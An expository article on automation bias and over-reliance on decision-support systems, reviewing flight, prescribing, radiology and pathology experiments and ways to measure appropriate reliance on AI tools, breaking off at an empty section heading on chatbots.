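# Automation bias and over-reliance on decision-support systems, with lessons for AI writing and research tools

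## What automation bias is and how it was first shown

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It arises when people work with decision-support systems, which are software that provides information, warnings or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include cockpit alerts, pharmacy software that checks for drug interactions, and chatbots that suggest references. Psychologists began studying the tendency in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers now also look for it in medicine, law and public administration.

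Suppose a copy editor is checking a reference list with software that compares each entry against a database. The software marks a correct publication year as wrong and proposes another. She accepts the change, even though she has the article open and it shows the original year. Following wrong automated advice is called a commission error. Another entry names the wrong author, but the database has no record of that article, so the software marks nothing and she reads past the mistake. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

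Both mistakes put a bad reference into print, but they need different remedies. When the editor accepted the wrong year, she saw a suggestion that she could have doubted. Nothing on the screen drew her attention to the wrong author, so a reminder attached to each suggestion would not have helped her catch it. The word "because" in the definition of an omission error also means that the software must have caused the error. If she would have missed the wrong author without any software, the software was not the cause, and only a comparison with unaided work can show whether she would have.

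Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. An editor who opens the article, misreads the date and then accepts the software's wrong year has over-relied on it, even though she checked the article herself. Under-reliance means rejecting the system's output when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case, and an overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of this. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 suggestions and a user accepts 90, her acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy, but the ten she rejected may all have been correct, in which case she accepted all ten of the tool's errors.

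Recent writers often merge the terms. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of the field, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition fits commission errors better than omission errors, where there is no recommendation to rely on.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley define four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If one case in a thousand is faulty, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds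 on 1% of normal cases will produce about ten false alarms for each real one, and many operators will start to ignore it. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) examine the role of trust in examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and whether trust leads to it depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. An operator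 may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a test of what people accept. Trust still matters because people tend to rely on automation they trust, and Lee and See describe how it can go wrong. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match what the system can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust can lead to disuse. Trust can also lack specificity. If the copy editor's software is excellent on publication years and poor on authors' names, but she trusts it equally on both, she may trust it the right amount on average but too little on years and too much on names.

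Complacency is a narrower idea than automation bias and means too little monitoring of a system that usually works. The editor who skims the unmarked entries is complacent in this sense, but accepting the wrong year is different because the editor saw the suggestion and acted on it. Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in both.

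### The simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provided the clearest early evidence that an aid can itself produce errors. Aviation Today described the study as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the procedure most fully in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, which funded the work.

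Eighty undergraduates each used a simplified flight display on a computer. With a joystick, they continuously kept a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour. They also watched a set of gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, they pressed the matching button, and if three did so together, they pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the participant did nothing. The session had eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

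Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no prompt when a response was due, so students could make an omission error, and on another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, so they could make a commission error. The other students worked through the same events with only the instruments.

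| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.03 answered correctly (94%) | 71.85 answered correctly (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong directive from the aid | 3.92 directives followed (65%) | No directive to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

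Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one. These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was about 94% both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. They still followed it in two out of three cases where the instruments on the same screen contradicted it.

The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but the means she reports work out to 59%. Students followed 65% of the wrong directives, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

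Students with the aid missed 41% of the events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The demands of the joystick task, the length of the session and any indifference among students taking part for course credit applied equally to both groups, so the difference of 38 percentage points is the effect of having the aid. Skitka concludes that a general tendency to complacency cannot account for the omissions, because students who had to watch the instruments themselves did so.

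Commission errors can't be compared in this way, because people working without the aid received no prompts to follow. The 65% is a base rate for this task and this aid. It doesn't show whether the students never looked at the gauges or looked at them and believed the aid instead.

The aid also helped. On the 88 events it handled correctly, it raised the number of right answers by about eleven. Compared with the unaided group, the aided students lost on average about 2.3 right answers to omission errors and 3.9 to wrong directives, which left a net gain of five over the whole session. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their 1999 paper that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the session as a whole.

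By a rough calculation, the aid added about an eighth of a correct answer for each event it got right and subtracted about half of one for each event it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on 20% of events instead of 12%, it would have brought no gain. Real users would presumably adjust somewhat to a worse aid. The calculation also treats all events as equal, whereas in a cockpit one missed fire can matter more than many well-timed button presses.

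The exact percentages apply only to this setting, in which novices did a simple task with an artificially high rate of failures. But the students could check the aid by glancing at instruments elsewhere on the screen that they knew to be infallible, and few people who use software at work have a check that easy and reliable. The pattern recurred in a second experiment in the NASA report, in which 144 students, working singly or in pairs, missed on average 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. Professional pilots are also susceptible. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots in one set of simulator trials shut down an engine because of a false fire message.

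### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments seem to show the reverse, with people choosing not to rely on a machine that performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's predictions beside the true results for 15 students, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

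The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for the business students, and 90 to 97% more on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the human. They were also less willing to choose the model, although the effect for this subgroup was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing the human forecasters' larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

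Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the contrary result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same figure, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. The measure was weight on advice:

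weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm, but only to 149 after the same advice from other people. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction.

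Much of the contradiction comes from whether people had seen the algorithm perform. Logg's participants knew nothing of its record. Dietvorst's participants who had not yet seen the model perform were likewise indifferent or inclined to choose it, as Logg and colleagues point out. The aversion set in after participants had watched it err. Preferences also depended on what the algorithm was compared with. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Expertise lowered the appeal further. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the same algorithmic advice.

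Algorithm appreciation differs from automation bias. Most of the advice in Logg's experiments was good, so moving towards it generally improved the answer. People even used it too little. When participants learned that an algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people, they gave its figure a weight of only 0.34, although they would have done better to adopt it outright.

Skitka's students kept following an aid they knew to be fallible, while Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model because of its mistakes. Seeing errors cannot fully explain the difference, since the students overestimated how often the aid failed. The form of the decision probably matters more. Dietvorst's participants received the true answer after each practice forecast, then made one deliberate choice that covered all the later forecasts. The students decided event by event, with a few seconds to respond while operating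 a joystick, and each time the prompt gave them an answer. A person may well refuse a tool when asked whether to adopt it, yet accept its wrong suggestions once it is running.

General preferences between humans and algorithms vary from person to person and can change. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, reports preliminary findings that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings, and that a significant number move towards the algorithm when they learn something about it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Software that drafts text allows this, because users can change any sentence before they keep it.

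## How to measure over-reliance on a tool

People's reports of how much they rely on a tool only weakly predict how they treat its suggestions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. A test of over-reliance therefore has to show people wrong suggestions and record what they do with them.

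### Recording an answer before and after the advice

Suppose a publisher wants to test its copy editors with the reference-checking software from the earlier example. For each reference, an editor must decide whether it is correct or faulty. The test runs in this order:

1. Someone checks a set of references against the original articles, so that the testers have the right answers.
2. The testers make sure that the software is wrong on some of the references. They can pick ones on which it has already failed, or plant seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in a system's output to test whether users catch them.
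3. The editor judges a reference without help and records her answer.
4. She sees the software's verdict.
5. She records a final answer, which may be the same as the first. She gets no feedback until the whole test is over.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) followed this order with 200 people who had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant read a review, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw a text classifier's prediction, and answered again. They judged two practice reviews with feedback and then 16 without, and earned an extra 12 cents for each correct decision.

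If testers don't record an editor's answer before she sees the software's verdict, they can't interpret her final answer. If she agrees with a wrong verdict, she may have changed her mind because of it, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. The software did harm in the first case and only failed to help in the second. Agreement with a correct verdict is just as ambiguous, because she may have been right before she saw it.

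A separate group working without the software can partly fill the gap by providing an unaided baseline, which is how well comparable people do the task alone. If unaided editors are right on 50% of the references where the software errs, and aided editors on 30%, the software's errors lower accuracy on those references by 20 percentage points on average. But this is a net figure, so the testers still won't know how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

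Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour being measured. The editor has to study the reference before she sees the verdict, whereas in ordinary work she may see the verdict first and never form her own view. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before taking advice. The size of its effect is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and showed some the AI's recommendation immediately and others only after a first prediction. They found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that people who answered first did better relative to the best score attainable in their condition.

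The distortion is probably worst for omission errors. Once an editor has searched a reference for mistakes on her own, the test can't show what she would have overlooked because the software marked nothing. To measure omissions, testers need one group that has the software from the start and another that never has it, as in the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Most researchers nevertheless ask for a first answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step order and four showed the advice from the start, with some doing both.

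### What the common measures count

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the tool in which the user changed to its answer. For numerical answers, the counterpart to the switch fraction is the weight on advice, a measure Logg and colleagues used. When there are only two possible answers, the weight is either 0 or 1 for each initial disagreement, so the average weight equals the switch fraction.

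None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. A weight of 0.45 describes a good move if the advice was close to the truth and a bad one if it was far off. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two ratios, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

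relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low first ratio means under-reliance, and a low second ratio means over-reliance. Both exclude cases in which the user and the tool agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer does not show whose judgement the user relied on.

Suppose an editor judges 200 references and the software is right on 160 of them. On her own, she is right on 110 of those 160 and on 20 of the other 40. The software could therefore help her correct 50 mistakes, but it could also lead her to change 20 right answers. After seeing its verdicts, she corrects 35 of the 50 mistakes and keeps 12 of the 20 right answers.

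| First answer | Software's verdict | Final answer | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

Her relative AI reliance is 35/50, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. She gets 110 + 35 + 12 = 157 answers right, or 78.5%. Alone she would have scored 65%, and the software alone would have scored 80%. If she had taken the right answer whenever either she or the software had it, she would have scored 180 out of 200, or 90%.

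The table assumes that she never changes an answer she shares with the software, though real users sometimes do. If she rechecked her answers and corrected five of the 20 shared mistakes, her accuracy would rise to 81%, but both ratios would stay the same.

Her final answers match the software's on 173 references, an agreement rate of 86.5%. She switched in 43 of 70 disagreements. Two other editors could start from the same first answers and produce exactly those figures with very different results:

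| | First editor | Second editor | Third editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Switch fraction | 43 of 70 | 43 of 70 | 43 of 70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 35/50 = 0.70 | 25/50 = 0.50 | 43/50 = 0.86 |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/20 = 0.60 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 68.5% | 86.5% |

The second editor abandoned 18 of the 20 correct answers that the tool contradicted, and the third abandoned none. A publisher who measured only how often they agreed with the tool, or even how often they switched to its answer, would conclude that both relied on it in the same way.

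Final accuracy can also mislead. If the first editor accepted every verdict, her accuracy would rise from 78.5% to 80%, but her relative self-reliance would drop to zero. The software is right in 50 of the 70 disagreements, so accepting every verdict corrects more errors than it introduces. An interface that only made people more compliant could therefore look like an improvement by this measure. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a 2025 paper, criticises researchers for treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

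The editor would have to accept at least 39 of the 50 useful corrections to beat the software while still resisting 12 wrong verdicts. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the predictions fell far short of that rate. They corrected 29.6% of their mistakes when the advice was right and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

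Both ratios are necessary because a design change can move them in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can hide such a drop in self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

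Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any final answer that matches wrong advice counts, whatever the user thought at first. Ten of their 22 studies use this definition, ten use Schemmer's, and two use a scheme that names each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. The follow rate on wrong advice, which is the share of wrong suggestions a user saw and adopted, is ambiguous in the same way. The first editor's final answers match 28 of the 40 wrong verdicts, or 70%. But she had made 20 of those mistakes on her own, and of the 20 references she first had right, she followed the wrong verdict on 8, or 40%. A published follow rate is hard to use without knowing which of these two rates it is.

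### The benchmark of a rational user

The first editor did worse than the software alone, which suggests that she should have relied on it more. Yet she also accepted eight wrong verdicts, which suggests that she should have relied on it less. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces such contradictions because it mixes how often a person follows advice with how well she chooses when to follow it.

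They separate the two by comparing the real user with an imaginary rational one who has the same information, knows how likely each source is to be right given that information, and chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff. The rational user's score without looking at individual cases is the baseline, which is 80% in the example because the best she could do is always follow the software. Her score when she can look at each case is the benchmark, the most that any real user could expect to achieve by choosing between the two answers.

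If perfect selection were possible, the benchmark would be 90%, and the rational user would side with the software in 50 of the 70 disagreements, or 71%. The editor did so in 43, or 61%, so by this definition she under-relies on it. The next step is to calculate what the rational user would score if she too could switch only 43 times. She would switch only to correct verdicts and finish with 173 right answers, or 86.5%, like the third editor in the table.

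The editor's shortfall of 11.5 percentage points from the benchmark has two parts. She lost 3.5 points (90 − 86.5) by following the software too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She lost the other 8 points (86.5 − 78.5) by following it on the wrong references, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 10 points, which gives 0.35 and 0.80. Telling this editor to trust the software more would at best address the smaller loss, so she would gain more from help recognising its mistakes.

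Perfect selection is too strict a standard if users have no way to notice some of the software's errors. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat each case as if its details determined the answer, which amounts to perfect selection when every case is different. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and check which source was right more often within each group. If printing a faulty reference is much worse than querying a correct one, testers can also score the two mistakes differently, which will change the rational user's choices.

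Separating how often people follow a tool from how well they choose when to follow it can overturn an experiment's conclusion. Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations improved performance when the AI was right and harmed it when the AI was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance. In a reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than a rational user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more.

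Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even a rational user would have gained little from considering the human answers. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people know when to overrule a tool, because they rarely have good reason to do so. Testers therefore need enough cases in which the user is likely to be right and the tool wrong.

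### Measures of influence

Newer measures aim to isolate what the tool changed. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an influence index as the agreement between user and tool after the advice minus their agreement before it, with both figures corrected for chance agreement. The paper applies the index to four medical studies with simulated AI support. In one, twelve radiologists looked for lesions in knee scans, and their final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures, and theirs matched in 72%. The influence index was about zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists changed their answers in only 6% of cases and mostly agreed with the AI because both were usually right. The spinal study used only 12 X-rays, so its result is imprecise, but the contrast shows that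 an agreement rate is a poor measure of influence.

The index doesn't show whether the influence was good. The three editors in the table would all have about the same value, because their agreement with the software rose from 65% to 86.5% in each case. For harm, Campagner and colleagues propose an odds ratio that compares how often wrong advice misled users with how often they rightly ignored it. They read values near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. The first editor scores about 0.65 and would pass, although she abandoned 40% of the right answers that the software contradicted. The ratio reaches 1 only when users abandon half of them. (The paper equates a value of 1 with a relative self-reliance of zero, but its formula gives 0.5.)

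Another measure in the same paper, appropriate influence, compares users' appropriate reliance with what chance would produce. When the user and the AI are both right, the user gets credit only if their confidence rose after seeing the advice. A doctor who was already right and certain therefore can't get credit. This may explain why the orthopaedists' appropriate influence was negative, at −0.22, even though the AI roughly halved their odds of making an error. Schemmer's ratios are easier for someone choosing a tool to interpret, provided that each is reported with the number of cases it is based on.

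All these measures describe a single test, and the first answers they use as a baseline may get worse over months of use. An editor whose own skill had declined could then seem to benefit more from the software simply because she made more mistakes for it to correct. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose switching the AI off at intervals and tracking how unaided performance changes. They combine this with a measure of how much better the person and AI perform together than the better of the two alone. For the first editor, that gain is (78.5 − 80)/80, or about −2%. Di Santi and Florida have tried the measures only in a computer simulation, but the periodic test without the tool is simple to add.

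### Rare errors and seeded tests

The more accurate a tool is, the fewer chances there are to see whether people catch its mistakes. Suppose a test contains 20 wrong verdicts and the editors follow 16 of them, a follow rate of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 18 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% to 98%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 58% to 92%. Narrowing the margin to ten points requires about 60 wrong verdicts, and five points requires about 250.

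Comparing two versions of the software requires even more wrong verdicts. If users follow 80% of 20 wrong verdicts with one version and 60% of 20 with the other, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the test hasn't shown that either version is better. Measuring relative self-reliance leaves fewer usable cases, because it counts only the wrong verdicts on references that the editor initially judged correctly. If the software errs on 2% of references and the editor is initially right on half of those, 1,000 references would yield about ten usable cases.

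Seeding a test with many errors can make the tool seem worse than it is. Users may become suspicious and reject more of its output, good and bad, than they would in normal work. The test would then understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although the classifier was 86% accurate on such reviews overall. They didn't test whether the higher error rate made participants more wary.

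Heavy seeding of errors may have mattered little in that study, because the participants were hardly better than chance at the task. If people are right 55% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will agree with an 86% accurate AI on about 54% of reviews and with a 50% accurate one on 50%. They could hardly notice that difference over 16 reviews. Experts who are right 90% of the time would notice, because they would agree with the better AI on about 79% of reviews and with the worse one on only 50%. Heavy seeding is therefore most likely to distort a test of skilled users, the people a publisher or a hospital would most want to test.

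Suspicion doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Skitka's students thought their aid was worse than it was and still followed most of its wrong directives. But how much suspicion reduces over-reliance will vary with the task, so it is safer to keep the test's error rate close to the tool's real one and spread the seeded errors over many people. If 30 editors each judge 100 references, and two of the verdicts each editor sees are seeded errors, the publisher gets 60 responses to wrong advice while each editor sees a 2% error rate, plus the software's own mistakes.

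Those 60 responses should involve many different mistakes, because if every editor saw the same two, the result would depend heavily on how easy those two were to catch. The seeded errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, since an absurd publication year tests much less than a plausible one. Two responses per person are too few to rate an individual editor, and an average can hide differences between people as large as those among Skitka's students. A publisher with enough staff can also check whether more frequent errors make editors suspicious by giving one group two seeded errors per 100 references and another group ten, then comparing how often each group follows the errors. If the test uses live manuscripts, someone has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any the editors missed before the text goes to print.

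## How often people follow wrong advice

In a 2012 review of the medical research on automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice from a decision-support system raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from a later review by Lyell and Coiera. The increase is relative, so its size in practice depends on how often doctors would have been wrong without the advice. Wrong advice would raise an unaided error rate of 40% to about 50%, and one of 10% to just under 13%.

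In the 2012 review, the rate of negative consultations, in which a doctor abandons a right answer for a wrong suggestion, ranged from 6% to 11%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed, because it is a share of all cases, and a negative consultation can happen only when the software is wrong and the doctor was initially right. If the software erred on 20% of cases and doctors would have got half of those right on their own, negative consultations would make up only 10% of all cases even if the doctors gave in every time.

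### Prescribing

The flight experiment had no unaided baseline for commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a task that provides one, because a person can wrongly leave out a safe medicine with or without an alert.

Researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a safe one. The program included a standard drug reference. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always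 double-check, and that they should follow the reference if the two disagreed.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The false alert accounts for almost all of the 64.3%, because students rarely left out the safe medicine without one. The software accounts for only part of the omission errors. Students missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines when the software failed to flag them, but they would have missed about half anyway, so the software added 28.7 percentage points. This cut the share of dangerous medicines they caught by more than half, from 51% on their own to 22% with the faulty software.

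Lyell and colleagues also report that wrong support increased the total number of prescribing errors by 86.6%. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the percentage compares raw counts from unequal numbers of scenarios. After they excluded scenarios in which a planned interruption had not occurred, 356 scenarios with wrong support remained, but only 324 with no support.

The students were novices, and no patient could be harmed. Half of the scenarios with software support contained wrong alerts, far more than a hospital would accept. But the students followed nearly two thirds of the false alerts even though they had a warning, a reliable reference and no second task competing for their attention.

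### Medical images

Professionals make omission errors just as often. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

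This gives three experiments that compare the same kind of miss with and without a tool:

| Task and participants | Missed without the tool | Missed when the tool gave no prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, 80 students | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Prescribing, 120 medical students | 49% | 78% | 29 points |
| Mammograms, 10 screening readers | 29% | 61% | 32 points |

The tasks range from very easy to very hard, yet in each study the tool's failure to flag a problem added roughly 30 to 40 points. Three studies are too few to show that the effect is constant, and the mammogram study was small and used a set with an unusually high number of AI errors. Still, a buyer with no data on a particular tool could reasonably expect an effect of about this size on the problems it doesn't flag.

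For wrong suggestions about images, the best-known experiment is that of Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

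| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. A hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed the effect of experience. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, though they still misjudged more than half of those images.

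These figures don't measure how often readers followed the suggestions, and they don't isolate the suggestions' effect. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the wrong ratings would have occurred anyway, and the gap would also have widened if the 12 images were harder than the others. A 60-point fall in accuracy leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain.

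A newer simulation found a much sharper division by experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 breast-imaging reports written by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each report carried an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was right in one version and wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one version. Residents in their first three years chose the right management for 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, they chose correctly in 23 of 25 judgements with a right estimate and 12 of 25 with a wrong one. Across all cases, residents in their fourth and fifth years did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

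The senior residents in this study were less experienced than the best radiologists in Dratsch's, but they resisted wrong advice far better. The wrong estimates were probably easier to recognise, since they differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read written findings instead of having to interpret images. On a five-point scale, the senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, compared with 3 for the junior residents. Experience seems to protect people when it lets them see that a particular suggestion is wrong, which depends on the mistake as well as the person.

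### A pathology experiment with a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system with its natural errors. They asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this first without the AI, and again two weeks later with its estimate on screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

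The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold, which was the correct side in 29 readings and the wrong side in 38. Those 38 are 7% of all aided readings. The paper reports this as its rate of automation bias, and it is within the range from the 2012 review.

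On this measure the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, but participants' estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A tool can improve the typical estimate and still move some estimates to the wrong side of a treatment threshold, so a test should score the decision that people will actually make.

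The 7% figure has two weaknesses. It includes the readings on which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often participants gave in when they were right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal in these estimates, and a person who first said 23% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how often that happens.

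Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 readings both with and without time pressure. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 19 cases in each condition and no significance test. Another plausible explanation is that participants moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure, giving it a weight of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without the countdown.

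All of these experiments took place outside ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study from routine care of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The acceptance rate was well below the rates in the flight and prescribing experiments.

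### Chatbots as advisers

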